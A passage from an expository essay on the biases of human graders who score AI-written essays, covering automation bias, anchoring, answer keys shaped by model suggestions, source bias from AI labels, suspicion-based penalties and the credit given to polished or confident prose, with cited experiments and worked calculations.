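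Goulas and colleagues explain the deference mainly by the teachers' belief that the AI was able and responsible. Their data fit this explanation poorly. It requires the AI label to have raised the teachers' opinion of the grader's ability, but teachers rated the AI as less able than the colleague even when the mark was harsh, though the gap was smaller in that case. The teachers also gave these ratings after marking the exercise, so those who had let a harsh mark stand already had a motive to think well of whoever gave it. Goulas and colleagues attribute 73% of the effect to perceived ability and 47% to perceived responsibility. These shares add up to more than 100% because the two ratings overlap and were analysed separately. They call this part of the evidence suggestive.

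A simpler possibility is that people associate harsh marks with a strict and careful grader, and expect a machine to be strict. The experiment doesn't test this directly.

The extra deference to harsh AI marks was largest among teachers under 51, those with postgraduate degrees, those in the humanities and those who felt confident with technology. Monash University presents the pattern among younger, better-qualified and more confident teachers as an established finding. According to the paper, however, the intervals for some of the groups overlap, so these differences may be partly chance.

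It is unclear how far the results apply to ordinary marking. Each teacher marked one short exercise in an online survey, and the mark had no consequences for a real pupil. Real essays also have no list of correct answers to count. Teachers might therefore rely more on the suggestion, because they have less to check it against, or they might rely more on their own reading.

### Which mistakes people let through

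Some wrong suggestions are much easier to catch than others. In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) asked 2,784 crowdworkers to check greenhouse gas figures that an AI had supposedly extracted from tables in company reports. The researchers had prepared these suggestions themselves, so they knew which were wrong. Each person checked ten suggestions, and the analysis covers the last seven, four of which contained an error.

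People caught 82% of the errors that looked like typing mistakes, such as two swapped digits, and about 77% of those where the figure belonged to a different year or emissions category. But they caught only 31% of the errors where a figure didn't meet one of the definitions in the instructions, although the definitions were on every screen.

Essay scores resemble the definitions more than the typing mistakes. To see that a 4 for "use of evidence" should have been a 2, a grader has to understand the criterion and apply it to the whole essay, so graders checking a machine's scores would probably miss many wrong ones. However, the 31% does not measure automation bias, because Beck and colleagues had no group that worked without suggestions. Many people might have misapplied the definitions on their own.

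They did randomly vary how much work it took to disagree. Half the crowdworkers had to type in the correct figure whenever they rejected a suggestion, and the other half only had to say it was wrong. Those who had to type a correction rejected fewer suggestions. They accepted more wrong figures and rejected fewer correct ones, so their overall accuracy was about the same. A marking system that makes teachers write a justification for changing a suggested score, but not for accepting it, may well have the same effect.

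Participants' attitudes to AI made a clear difference, but neither a bonus for the most accurate workers nor the quality of the first three suggestions did. About 1,200 of the participants had answered a survey about AI and automation at least a week earlier. Those who viewed AI more favourably accepted more of the wrong figures. Sceptics rejected more of the correct figures but were still more accurate overall.

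This result is compatible with the Greek experiment, where teachers had a low opinion of the AI and deferred to it anyway. Beck and colleagues compared people with one another, and sceptics can defer less than enthusiasts while still deferring too much. Scepticism helped in their study because more than half of the suggestions were wrong. If nearly all had been right, the people who rejected the most would probably have done worst.

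### Comparing a judgement with an earlier, unaided one

*Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026) tested how an AI's suggestions change experts' judgements by first recording their judgements without the suggestions. Twenty-eight pathology specialists each estimated the percentage of tumour cells in 20 tissue images. Two weeks later they estimated the same images again, this time with an AI program's prediction beside each one. The predictions came from a real program and were accurate for about half the images.

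This design gives separate measures of anchoring and automation bias. For anchoring, Rosbach and colleagues calculated how far the final estimates depended on the specialist's own first estimate and how far on the AI's prediction:

final estimate ≈ 0.55 × own first estimate + 0.44 × AI's prediction.

The full equation also includes a constant and a term for differences between specialists. Specialists gave the AI almost as much weight as themselves, and moved towards it whether or not this brought them closer to the truth.

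Rosbach and colleagues used a stricter test for automation bias, counting only the cases in which a specialist had been right but switched to a wrong answer after seeing the AI's wrong prediction. An answer counted as right if it fell on the correct side of 25%, a threshold for one kind of genetic test. Specialists made such a switch in 38 of the 560 aided judgements, or about 7%. In another 29, a correct prediction led a specialist to correct a mistake.

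A specialist can make this error only when the first estimate was right and the AI was wrong. There must have been far fewer than 560 such cases, so the error rate among them would be higher than 7%.

The two measures also overlap. Suppose a specialist first estimates 20% and the AI predicts 40%. With the weights above, and ignoring the constant, the specialist's final estimate would be about 29%. This is only part of the way to the AI's prediction, but it crosses the 25% threshold and so counts as automation bias. Some of the 38 cases may be ordinary anchoring that happened near the threshold.

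The study also lacked a comparison in which specialists made their second estimates without the AI. People who look at the same image twice often give different answers, and a fresh look would tend to agree with the AI's prediction because both depend on what is in the image. So part of the 0.44, and some of the 38 reversals, might have appeared even if the specialists had never seen the prediction. Still, a weight this large is unlikely to be entirely an artefact, especially as it rose from 0.41 to 0.48 when the specialists had only ten seconds per image. More experienced specialists relied on the AI less.

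Giving weight to advice can be reasonable. If two estimates are independent and equally good, their average is better than either one, for the same reason that averaging several graders reduces noise. The specialists' estimates did improve. With no time limit, their average error fell from 13.6 to 11.7 percentage points. That is a benefit for a hospital, but the improved estimates would be a poor standard for judging the AI, because the AI helped to produce them.

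### When the model helps to write its own answer key

A little algebra shows how serious this can be. Suppose a grader would give an essay the score x alone, but sees a machine's score m first and gives it a weight w. The grader's aided score is

x′ = (1 − w)x + wm,

so its distance from the machine's score is

x′ − m = (1 − w)(x − m).

If graders give the machine's score a weight of one half, every disagreement between a grader and the machine shrinks by half, regardless of which was right. In the earlier example, an essay deserved a 4. If the machine gives it a 3, graders with no bias of their own will give it 3.5 on average. The graders now share a bias that came from the machine, and their scores look more reliable because their disagreements with one another also shrink by half.

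Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025), in *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, measured this effect with 410 crowdworkers, who produced more than 7,000 annotations. In the main task, workers labelled 200 excerpts from conversations in New York about health and vaccination during the pandemic, choosing from 20 labels such as "Not wanting to get the virus" and "Employers". Five people labelled each excerpt, and a label counted if at least three chose it. Some people worked without help. Others saw labels suggested by GPT-4, shown as a plain list, a list that named AI as its source, or options already highlighted on the screen.

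When people worked alone, their majority labels overlapped with GPT-4's suggestions by 40%, compared with 81–87% when they saw the suggestions. All five people agreed with GPT-4 in 38% of cases when the labels were already highlighted, up from 8%.

People followed the plain list, which did not mention AI, about as readily as the list that did. Some may have guessed its source, but the result still suggests that much of the effect comes from seeing a plausible answer rather than from special trust in machines. This fits the Greek experiment, where the label mattered less than the error that remained under both labels.

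Schroeder and colleagues then scored GPT-4 against the human labels using F1, a common measure of how well a program finds the right items. F1 combines precision, the share of the program's labels that are correct, with recall, the share of the correct labels that the program finds:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

F1 runs from 0 to 1 and is high only when precision and recall are both high. Suppose a model puts a certain label on 20 excerpts. People working alone put it on 12, and only 4 of these are among the model's 20. Precision is 4/20, recall is 4/12, and F1 is 0.25. Suppose a second group sees the model's labels, accepts 14 of them and adds 2 of its own. Precision becomes 14/20, recall 14/16, and F1 about 0.78. The model's labels are the same in both cases, and F1 rises only because the human labels used as the answer key are closer to them.

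Similarly, GPT-4's average F1 across the 20 labels in the experiment was 0.47 against the unaided labels and 0.79 against the labels from people who had seen its suggestions. The largest increase was for "Health Education & Support", from 0.20 to 0.76. For Llama, an open model made by Meta, the average rose from 0.44 against the unaided labels to 0.79 against the labels from people who had seen Llama's suggestions.

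The higher F1 is not evidence of quality, because a model's score rises by much the same amount whether its suggestions lead people to wrong labels or correct ones. The suggestions may still have improved the labels. The unaided crowdworkers often disagreed, and GPT-4's suggestions may have helped them notice things they had overlooked. The experiment cannot rule this out, because nobody had an independent set of correct labels. Schroeder and colleagues note that nobody would deliberately test a model on labels it had influenced, but they worry that people will do so without noticing, because a person has reviewed every label.

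The change could also affect what researchers conclude about why New Yorkers got vaccinated. In the unaided labels, "Basing decisions on data" was the least common personal motive, with 4 excerpts. In one of the aided sets, it had 19 and tied for second most common.

The usual quality checks would not have revealed a problem either. People with suggestions failed the comprehension questions no more often than people without them, and they felt more confident in their answers. They were also no faster, so checking for suspiciously quick answers would not have exposed careless work.

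### Graders who ask a chatbot on their own

The researchers in these experiments knew which graders had seen a machine's answer, but researchers in ordinary studies may not. A grader who finds an essay tedious can paste it into a chatbot, ask for a score and enter the result, which the dataset will record as a manual score.

The best-known early estimate of how many crowdworkers use language models comes from Veselovsky, Ribeiro and West (2023), in *Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence*. They paid workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk to summarise the abstracts of medical papers. Using keystrokes and a program trained to recognise machine-written text, they estimated that 33–46% of the workers had used a language model. In a later experiment, members of the same group put the figure at around 30%, and roughly halved it by asking people not to use a model and making it harder to copy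 and paste. Zhang, Xu and Alvero (2025), in *Generative AI Meets Open-Ended Survey Responses*, surveyed people who take part in online research, and 34% said they had used a language model to help them answer open-ended questions.

All of these figures concern writing, and the rate for scoring could be higher or lower. Giving a score takes less effort than writing a summary, so graders have less to gain from cheating. But cheating is also harder to detect, because a score has no writing style that may reveal a chatbot. Professional graders might behave differently from crowdworkers, though they also have access to the tools. Nearly half of the teachers in Goulas and colleagues' survey used AI at least weekly to prepare lessons, and about a quarter had never done so. The survey results don't show whether teachers secretly used it to mark.

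Even if only a third of graders consulted a chatbot, about 70% of essays scored by three graders would have at least one score that came partly from a machine. If those graders copied the chatbot's score, the average would move a third of the way towards it, the same shift as if every grader saw the score and gave it a weight of one third.

The harm is greatest when a study tests an LLM judge, since the judge may then be compared with its own scores. Using a different model as the judge would reduce the problem but not remove it. Schroeder and colleagues found that Llama's F1 was 0.62 against GPT-4's labels but 0.44 against labels from unaided people. The LLM judges that Corsi and colleagues tested on psychology assignments also tended to err in the same direction. An LLM judge can therefore appear more accurate when graders secretly used a chatbot, even one from another company.

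### When the grader has only the essay

No one in these experiments scored machine-written essays. The Greek teachers marked pupils' exercises, and the other participants worked on tissue images, emissions figures and conversations between New Yorkers. The results apply to AI essays when a marking platform shows graders a machine's suggested score, or when graders look for one themselves, as they might if they work unsupervised at home.

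Automation bias was therefore a poor reason for Bevilacqua and colleagues to leave human graders out of their study, if someone could have made sure that the graders did the scoring themselves.

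## Graders who know or suspect that a machine wrote the text

A grader who works alone and sees no suggested score may still know or guess that a machine wrote the essay. This can cause source bias, where two copies of the same essay get different scores because one is labeled "written by a student" and the other "written by ChatGPT".

In most experiments, graders give a text a lower score when it carries ChatGPT's name. If they deferred to a machine author as people defer to a machine's suggested score, they would score it higher. The phrase "human-automation biases", used by Bevilacqua and colleagues, could therefore cover two errors that push the scores of GPT essays in opposite directions. One person can make both errors, as the Greek teachers did when they thought less of the AI than of a human colleague but corrected its harsh marks less than the colleague's.

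### Queneau against GPT-4

Raymond Queneau's *Exercises in Style* (1947) tells one trivial story about a bus passenger ninety-nine times, for instance as a dream or a sonnet. In *The Human-Authorship Halo*, Haverals and Martin (2026) used thirty of these versions in Barbara Wright's English translation. For each one they gave GPT-4 the plainest version of the story and a short instruction, such as to rewrite it as science fiction. They did not select or improve the results.

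Each of 556 people read five pairs of passages and chose the passage in each pair that better matched the intended style. They were randomly assigned to one of three conditions. The first group saw the passages labeled only "A" and "B", with no mention of AI anywhere in the task. The second group saw the true labels, "Human-written, by Queneau (transl. Wright)" and "AI-generated, written by GPT-4". The third group saw these labels swapped.

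Without labels, people chose GPT-4's version 55.3% of the time. They chose it 47.8% of the time with true labels and 61.5% with reversed labels. Haverals and Martin measure bias as the difference between the two labelled conditions, 13.7 percentage points. The passages were the same throughout, so the labels must have caused the shift.

However, one of the labels also named an author and his translator, so the labels differed in more than human versus machine. Most participants had never heard of *Exercises in Style*, but a translator's name suggests published literature even to someone who does not recognise it. Part of the 13.7 points may come from respect for a published author, which a schoolchild's essay would not receive.

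One exercise, a lipogram (a text that avoids a particular letter, here "e"), suggests that the bias may have a limit. Wright's lipogram follows the rule, while GPT-4's breaks it nine times. When GPT-4's lipogram carried Queneau's name, 6 of 33 people chose it, compared with 12 of 31 when it was labeled correctly. With so few people, the drop could be chance, but there is no sign that the human label made anyone more lenient. Readers may apply a rule whatever the label when they can check it, but essay rubrics contain few such rules.

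Haverals and Martin also gave the task to thirteen AI models, including GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama 4 Maverick. The models chose GPT-4's version 49.4% of the time without labels, 29.8% with true labels and 64.1% with reversed labels, a bias of 34.3 points. All thirteen had a larger bias than the human average. The neutral labels "AI-authored" and "Human-authored" produced about the same result, so Queneau's fame does not explain the bias. The researchers did not test the neutral labels on people.

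In the Cockney exercise, the models chose GPT-4's version in 9 of 39 runs under true labels and 35 of 39 under reversed labels. On the lipogram, where people had held to the rule, the models chose GPT-4's text in 11 of 38 runs under true labels and 23 of 36 under reversed labels. The short reasons they wrote for their choices also changed with the labels. In the Cockney exercise, Wright's heavy phonetic spelling drew praise for its commitment to the accent when it was labeled human, but one model called it "nearly incomprehensible" when it was labeled AI.

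These models are now old, and newer ones may behave differently. But anyone who replaces human graders with LLM judges to avoid source bias should hide the labels from the judges too. The same precaution makes sense when models review research papers.

### How large is the bias in points?

An earlier experiment, *Human Bias in the Face of AI*, used the same three conditions in 2024 with the plain labels "Human Generated" and "AI Generated". Crowdworkers made 16,200 judgements comparing human and AI versions of Wikipedia introductions, news summaries and persuasive paragraphs. The table shows the percentage of choices that favoured the AI text in each experiment.

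| Task and judges | No labels | True labels | Reversed labels | Shift (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Literary style, 556 people | 55.3 | 47.8 | 61.5 | 13.7 |
| Literary style, 13 AI models | 49.4 | 29.8 | 64.1 | 34.3 |
| Wikipedia introductions, crowdworkers | 51.2 | 35.2 | 68.4 | 33.2 |
| News summaries, crowdworkers | 55.0 | 39.2 | 76.5 | 37.3 |
| Persuasive paragraphs, crowdworkers | 51.1 | 36.3 | 68.4 | 32.1 |

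The crowdworkers' shift was more than twice that of Queneau's readers, even though the crowdworkers' labels named no famous author. A large effect therefore does not require prestige.

A shift in choices is not the same as a shift in scores. When two texts are about equally good, a slight preference for one label can decide many choices. Suppose a reader forms a noisy impression of each text and picks the one that seems better. Let d be the AI text's average lead without labels, β the advantage of a human label over an AI label, and σ the standard deviation of the difference between the two impressions. If the noise follows a normal distribution, the share of choices that go to the AI text is

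Φ((d − β)/σ) with true labels, and

Φ((d + β)/σ) with reversed labels,

where Φ is the function that converts a lead into a probability of winning. Haverals and Martin's figures for people then give β ≈ 0.17σ. They also imply that people without labels should choose the AI text 54.7% of the time, close to the actual 55.3%.

If each impression is as noisy as the scores in the earlier example, with a standard deviation of 0.6 on a six-point scale, then σ is 0.6 × √2, or 0.85, and β is about 0.15 points. The same calculation for the Wikipedia introductions gives about 0.36 points. These figures are rough because nobody in either experiment gave a score and the model leaves out differences between pairs of texts. They suggest that a shift of 33 percentage points can come from a bias of a third of a point, which is small for one essay but large for a study in which human and AI essays differ by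 half a point.

### Experiments with ratings

The largest body of evidence on ratings concerns creative writing. *The Artificial Intelligence Disclosure Penalty* (Raj, Berg and Seamans, 2026) reports 16 preregistered experiments with 27,491 participants. People rated the same writing lower when they believed that an AI model had written it or helped write it. The University of Michigan's *Lit bots beware* puts the average penalty at 6.2%. The experiments did not test how good AI writing is, as Raj told PsyPost, because only the supposed author changed.

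Todasco and Cesare (2026) found no reliable penalty for stories labeled as AI-written in *Know Your Author*. They had Claude 3.7 Sonnet write two stories of about 200 words and presented each one as the work of "J. Taylor, an American short fiction writer", as the work of Claude, or with no author. The 254 participants in the analysis rated creativity, enjoyment, originality and willingness to recommend on seven-point scales. The average rating was 4.72 with the human label, 4.52 with the AI label and 4.37 with no label, differences that could have been due to chance.

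That null result is weak evidence against a penalty. The published averages and standard deviations give a 95% interval for the AI penalty of about −0.24 to 0.64 points. The experiment is therefore compatible with no penalty and with the 6.2% penalty that Raj and colleagues found, which would be about 0.3 points here.

The labels had a much larger effect on how long participants thought the story had taken to write. They guessed 148 minutes if they thought it was Taylor's and 6 minutes if they thought it was Claude's. Those who guessed longer times also enjoyed the story more. People may use effort as a clue to quality, but effort earns no credit under a rubric that covers only the text. However, Todasco and Cesare did not vary the apparent effort directly, and people who like a story may assume that it took longer to write.

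Participants who viewed AI unfavourably were less willing to recommend the story when it was attributed to Claude, while those who viewed AI favourably showed no such gap. Some graders can therefore clearly penalise text labelled as AI-written even when the average effect is near zero. A study that recruited only enthusiasts or only sceptics would find a different average.

An AI label can lower a text's ratings without changing how readers behave. In an experiment by Martin Abel of Bowdoin College, 654 people assessed a short story labelled as written by either a human or AI. They rated it lower with the AI label, but spent as long reading it and would pay as much to finish it. This is reassuring for studies of what people read or buy, but not for studies that use the ratings themselves.

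None of these experiments had trained graders score essays on a rubric. *Understanding Reader Perception Shifts upon Disclosure of AI Authorship* (Nakano, Takezawa and colleagues, 2026) cites the closest study, in which readers gave essays lower quality ratings after learning that AI had helped to write them. A Utrecht University project, *Grading in the age of AI*, includes an experiment on teachers who suspect AI use or learn of it. For now, any estimate of the size of the penalty in essay grading is an extrapolation from experiments on stories, summaries and style exercises.

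### Suspicion without a label

Blind scoring prevents labels from biasing graders, but they can still guess whether a human or a machine wrote the text. In the unlabelled condition of *Human Bias in the Face of AI*, crowdworkers first guessed which text a human had written and then chose the one they preferred. The accuracy of their guesses was close to chance, but their preferences were still statistically related to those guesses.

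Studies that compare human and AI writing may encourage graders to guess which texts a machine wrote. *Is This Book AI-Generated?* (2026), an analysis of suspicion in online book reviews, cites research showing that distrust of AI text arises when readers believe they are reading a mix of human and AI texts. Graders who learn that a study includes both kinds are in the same position.

Some scoring forms prompt graders to consider whether a machine wrote the text. The rubric in *Effects of Varying LLM Access on Essay Writing Behavior* (2026) has a row for whether the essay seems human-written, alongside rows for qualities such as sentence structure and grammar. A grader who has just ticked "mostly written with the help of AI" can no longer be treated as blind.

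### Five admissions officers

The most detailed evidence on suspicion comes from *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (Isley, Gaebler and Goel, 2026), which studied 7,462 applications to an American master's programme in public policy between 2020 and 2025. From 2023, the programme forbade applicants to use generative AI but did not check for it. The study counted an essay as AI-written if GPTZero, a commercial AI-text detector, classified it as such with high confidence. In 2025, 56% of applicants submitted at least one such essay. Before ChatGPT, GPTZero had flagged fewer than 1%.

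In 2023 and 2024, each AI-written essay was associated with a 7.7 percentage point lower chance of admission. After Isley and colleagues adjusted for about 400 applicant characteristics, such as grades and work experience, the gap was 1.5 points per essay. It rose to 2.6 points when they also adjusted for essay quality, because the AI-written essays were better on average, which had hidden part of the penalty. Applicants who used AI submitted 2.3 such essays on average, so the typical penalty was about 6 points. These adjustments cannot account for every difference between applicants who use AI and those who do not.

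Graders can only penalize AI use if they notice it, so the researchers asked five admissions officers to read 100 essays, half of them AI-written, from applicants with similar profiles. The officers rated each essay on two six-point scales, one for quality and one for how likely it was that AI had written it, from "very likely human" to "very likely AI". Four officers rated all 100 essays and one rated 60, which gave 460 pairs of ratings.

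The officers recognised AI essays with an AUC (area under the curve) of 0.70. This is the probability that a randomly chosen AI essay has a higher suspicion rating than a randomly chosen human essay, with ties counted as half. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect discrimination gives 1. The officers varied a good deal, and one rated nearly every essay "moderately likely human". About a third of the essays that officers placed on the AI side of the scale were human according to GPTZero.

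Officers gave lower quality ratings to essays they suspected were AI-generated. Isley and colleagues ran a regression that controlled for a machine measure of each essay's quality and for whether GPTZero had flagged it. Each step up the suspicion scale was associated with a quality rating 0.12 points lower (95% interval roughly 0.03 to 0.21). At that rate, an essay rated "very likely AI" would score 0.6 points lower than an equally good one rated "very likely human". But the drop was concentrated in the "very likely AI" category, which accounted for only 22 of the 460 ratings.

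The average penalty for AI essays is smaller than 0.6 points, because the officers missed many of them and suspected many human essays. If suspicion ratings are roughly normal with a standard deviation of 1.5, an AUC of 0.70 means that the officers rated AI essays about 1.1 steps more suspicious than human essays on average. At 0.12 points per step, the average penalty is about 0.13 points.

### Did suspicion lower the scores?

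Isley and colleagues interpret the result as evidence that the officers penalised AI use itself. An officer may instead suspect an essay because it is vague and could have been about any applicant, and mark it down for the same reason. The essay would then deserve its low rating, and the officer would have given it even without suspecting AI.

The adjustment for quality is meant to exclude this, so much depends on how the researchers measured quality. A language model scored each essay on seven dimensions, including grammar, clarity, voice and commitment to public service. The researchers then weighted the seven scores to best predict the same five officers' quality ratings. They fitted the weights without the 22 "very likely AI" ratings, to keep the penalty out of the measure.

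This precaution could have distorted the result in either direction. If milder suspicion also lowered ratings, the remaining 438 ratings still contained some of the penalty. The weights may then have reflected that penalty, for example by being too high for "voice", and the adjustment would have removed part of the bias it was supposed to reveal. Alternatively, the 22 omitted ratings may have gone to essays with real faults that were rare elsewhere. The weights would then not have reflected how much those faults mattered, and the regression would have attributed their effect to suspicion.

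The measure is also incomplete, since its 0.70 correlation with the officers' average ratings leaves about half of the variation unexplained. Some of this is noise, but some may be quality that an experienced reader notices and the measure does not capture. The "very likely AI" essays also scored lower on the machine measure, though not as low as the officers rated them, so at least part of the officers' low opinion had a basis in the text.

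One result favours Isley and colleagues' reading. With suspicion and measured quality held constant, actual AI authorship made almost no difference to the ratings (0.02 points, with an interval from about −0.18 to 0.22). If AI essays had serious faults that the machine measure missed, the officers should have marked them down even when they did not suspect AI. The result is not decisive, because noticing those faults may be what made an officer suspicious.

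Each officer also gave both ratings together, so an officer who disliked an essay for any reason might have been readier to attribute it to a machine. Because all five officers read from the same set of essays, one could hold the text constant by comparing officers who disagreed about the authorship of the same essay. But this comparison would not distinguish an officer who penalised AI from one who spotted a fault that the others overlooked. To distinguish them, an experimenter has to assign the belief about authorship at random, as the label experiments do.

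The label experiments show that people can rate the same text lower when they believe an AI wrote it, and the admissions study shows that experienced readers form such beliefs without a label. Some of the 0.12 is therefore probably source bias, though nobody knows how much.

### Who can recognise AI prose?

Early studies suggested that blind scoring would be easy to maintain. Clark, August and colleagues (2021), in *All That's 'Human' Is Not Gold*, asked crowdworkers whether a person or a machine had written short stories, news articles and recipes. Half of the texts were human. The crowdworkers were right 57.9% of the time when the machine was GPT-2, but only 49.9% of the time when it was the newer GPT-3, which is no better than guessing. They relied on spelling, grammar and style more than on content, and often cited the same feature for opposite answers. Brief training with examples raised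 accuracy on the GPT-3 task to 55% at most.

Teachers know how students write, but they often failed to recognise ChatGPT's essays in *Do teachers spot AI?* (Fleckenstein, Meyer and colleagues, 2024). The researchers gave teachers two ChatGPT essays and two by learners of English. The 89 trainee teachers correctly identified 45% of the ChatGPT essays and 54% of the students', though their average confidence was about 77%. The 200 experienced teachers seem not to have expected a machine to write badly. They identified 64.5% of the good ChatGPT essays but only 11% of the weak ones, which the researchers had obtained by asking ChatGPT for an essay that would earn a low score.

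They also suspected 37% of the good student essays. Cox, Heyman and colleagues asked high school teachers to pick the ChatGPT essay from each of a series of pairs. The teachers were right 70% of the time, and well-written student essays were again especially hard to tell apart from ChatGPT's. According to TESOL's *(How) Can I Tell If ChatGPT Wrote My Students' Assignments?*, teachers tend to treat errors as a sign that a student wrote the text. This puts students who write well under suspicion.

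Among Fleckenstein and colleagues' experienced teachers, those who believed that ChatGPT had written an essay did not score it lower. For good student essays, suspicion was associated with scores an estimated 0.6 points or so higher on the seven-point scale, though the researchers did not test that figure separately. These teachers may have had no source bias, perhaps because no real student stood to gain from cheating. But if they tended to suspect the best essays, the quality that aroused suspicion would also have raised the scores and could have hidden a penalty. The admissions officers tended to suspect weaker essays, so in their case the confounding would exaggerate any penalty. Among the trainees, the pattern was mixed.

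The admissions officers had to consider AI authorship after every essay, which may have made them more suspicious than they would be in ordinary work. The markers in a University of Reading test, reported by EdTech Chronicle, did not know about the test. Peter Scarfe and colleagues submitted AI-written work under the names of invented students, and 94% of it went undetected. Some markers may have had doubts that they could not prove and did not report, and these could still have affected their marks.

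Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer (2025), in *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks*, found that people who often use language models for writing are far better at recognising AI text. They paid freelancers to read 300 articles, half written by humans and half by GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet or o1-Pro. Four people who rarely used language models, or did not use them for writing, labelled 57% of the AI articles and 52% of the human ones as AI. In the same test, five who often used them for writing and editing labelled 93% of the AI articles and 4% of the human ones as AI. The majority vote of these five was wrong on only one of the 300 articles. As a group, they could still recognise AI articles that had been paraphrased or written by a model prompted to sound more human.

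They received no training or feedback. They looked for words that models overuse, such as "crucial" and "vibrant", for formulaic structure and for vaguely optimistic endings. Individual experts still made mistakes. One recognised 17% of the articles by o1-Pro and none of those it had written to seem human, apparently because this reader took informality as a human trait. Russell and colleagues recruited the other experts after noticing the first one's success, so the five show what is possible rather than what is typical. The models date from 2024, and current ones may write differently.

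### Experienced graders are the hardest to blind

The two groups of freelancers make it possible to calculate what happens when graders with different experience share the same prejudice. Suppose a grader takes c points off any text that seems to be by a machine. If the grader suspects a share h of AI texts and a share f of human texts, AI texts lose on average

c × (h − f)

points relative to human texts. This is the differential bias that suspicion causes.

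The same prejudice distorts a comparison between AI and human texts far more when the grader is good at spotting AI. If the penalty c is half a point, the inexperienced group would put AI texts at a disadvantage of 0.5 × (0.57 − 0.52), or about 0.03 points. They would take marks off roughly half of all texts, which would make their scores noisier and a little lower overall but hardly affect the comparison. For the experienced group, the disadvantage would be 0.5 × (0.93 − 0.04), or about 0.45 points.

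This makes it harder to choose graders, because those who have read a lot of AI prose may also be less easily impressed by a smooth paragraph with little in it. Hiring people who have never used a chatbot would protect the blinding but lose that experience. It may also become impractical, since many of the Greek teachers already used AI to prepare lessons, though that may not have taught them to recognise AI essays.

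Experienced users may have a smaller c, which would reduce the problem. In Nakano and colleagues' experiment, 261 Japanese participants rated the author of a text before and after learning that AI had written or edited part of it. Ratings of the author's competence and trustworthiness generally fell, but less among participants who knew more about AI. Todasco and Cesare's result about attitudes suggests the same, to the extent that people with more experience of AI also approve of it more. Yet in the example above, the experienced graders' penalty would have to be nearly eighteen times smaller to cancel their advantage in detection. Neither experiment shows a difference close to that size, and Nakano and colleagues measured opinions of the author, which may change more than scores of the text.

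### When marking down an AI essay is fair

Whether a penalty counts as bias depends on what the score is for. In a study comparing the quality of essays by GPT and by pupils, the score should measure only the text, so the author's identity is irrelevant. A school exam uses the text to measure a pupil. An essay written by ChatGPT is little evidence of how well the pupil can write, and a teacher who ignored this would not be measuring the pupil's ability. The admissions programme had an even clearer reason to penalise AI-generated text, since applicants had signed a statement that they had not used AI.

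Even then, suspicion does not justify simply deducting points. Let q be the ability that an essay would show if the pupil wrote it, p the probability that a machine wrote it, and μ the average ability of pupils who submit machine-written essays. If such an essay reveals nothing more about its pupil, the best estimate of the pupil's ability is

(1 − p)q + pμ.

Suppose p is 0.4 and μ is 3.5 on a six-point scale. If an essay is worth 5, the pupil's estimated ability is 4.4, so the suspicion lowers the estimate. If the essay is worth 2, the estimate is 2.6. The suspicion raises it because a poor machine-written essay is no evidence that the pupil writes poorly. A fixed deduction for every suspicious essay therefore mismeasures ability. It makes sense only as a punishment, which requires better evidence than a grader's impression.

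Penalising writers based on graders' guesses about AI use would punish many honest ones if the guesses were only as accurate as those seen so far. In a set where half the essays were AI-written, a third of those that Isley and colleagues' officers judged to be AI-written were not. If only a tenth of the set had been AI-written, the same skill would have produced mostly false accusations. The Korean study *When LLM Essays Outscore Student Essays* (2026) rejects any use of its rubric scores or source judgements to accuse individual students. A school that wants to act on AI use can investigate it separately and leave the quality score alone. Once suspicion has affected the score, nobody can tell whether a 3 meant a weak argument or a strong one that sounded like ChatGPT.

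## Graders misled by polished prose

Surface bias is the tendency of graders to give polished writing more credit than the criteria allow. It can lead them to score an AI essay too high even when they see no label, don't suspect that AI wrote it and get no advice from a machine.

Graders can reasonably treat polish and length as signs of good content when pupils wrote the essays. A pupil who spells correctly, links sentences smoothly and fills three pages has usually worked hard and understood the topic, and a teacher with thirty essays to mark cannot check every claim. But a language model writes smooth, correct sentences whether or not its argument is any good.

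A simple calculation gives an idea of the size of the error. Suppose pupils' arguments average 3.5 on a six-point scale, with a standard deviation of 1.2, and the quality of the argument correlates with polish at 0.6. If an essay's polish is two standard deviations above average, a grader can expect its argument to be worth 3.5 + 0.6 × 1.2 × 2, or 4.94. The grader also reads the argument, with an error that has a standard deviation of 0.6. The most accurate estimate combines the two:

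estimate = 0.72 × grader's reading + 0.28 × score expected from polish.

For pupils' essays, this estimate is right on average and more accurate than the reading alone. But if GPT writes an equally polished essay with an average argument, worth 3.5, the estimate is 3.9. A hurried grader, whose reading error is twice as large, should rely more on polish when marking pupils, giving it a weight of 0.61, and would score the GPT essay at about 4.4. Averaging several graders' scores will not help if they all rely on polish in this way.

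### Confident answers and missed errors

*Human Feedback Is Not Gold Standard* (Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo, 2023) tested whether a confident tone makes people overlook factual errors. The researchers had five language models write news summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides, with a hidden instruction to sound either authoritative and persuasive or cautious and unsure. Other instructions asked for simple or technical language. Crowdworkers, told to look up facts on Google or Wikipedia, then marked the errors in 1,500 answers. The researchers checked 300 of these themselves.

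| Tone of the answers | Factual errors according to crowdworkers | Factual errors according to the researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| No instruction about tone | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% |

The figures are the share of answers with an error, excluding refusals. Crowdworkers reported more than half as many errors as the researchers did in cautious answers, but less than a tenth as many in assertive ones. They thought the assertive answers were the most accurate, while the researchers found them the least accurate.

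The researchers' figures come from only about 60 answers in each tone, so the higher error count in the assertive answers may be due to chance. The widening gap between crowdworkers and researchers is harder to attribute to chance. However, the instructions changed more than the tone. Cautious answers tended to be shorter and make fewer claims, and the errors in assertive answers may have been harder to find for reasons other than tone. The experiment is therefore good evidence that crowdworkers miss errors in assertive answers, but weaker evidence that the tone causes this.

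Technical language had no such effect. Crowdworkers reported factual errors in 4.4% of the technical answers and 5.1% of the simple ones.

In an earlier round with 900 answers, Hosking and colleagues asked one group of crowdworkers to mark errors and another to rate overall quality from 1 to 5. A refusal to answer lowered the quality rating most, and factual errors lowered it much less. The researchers call the crowdworkers' agreement about factual errors good (0.64 on a chance-corrected scale), but graders who overlook the same errors will also agree.

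### Ten cups of coffee and a flute

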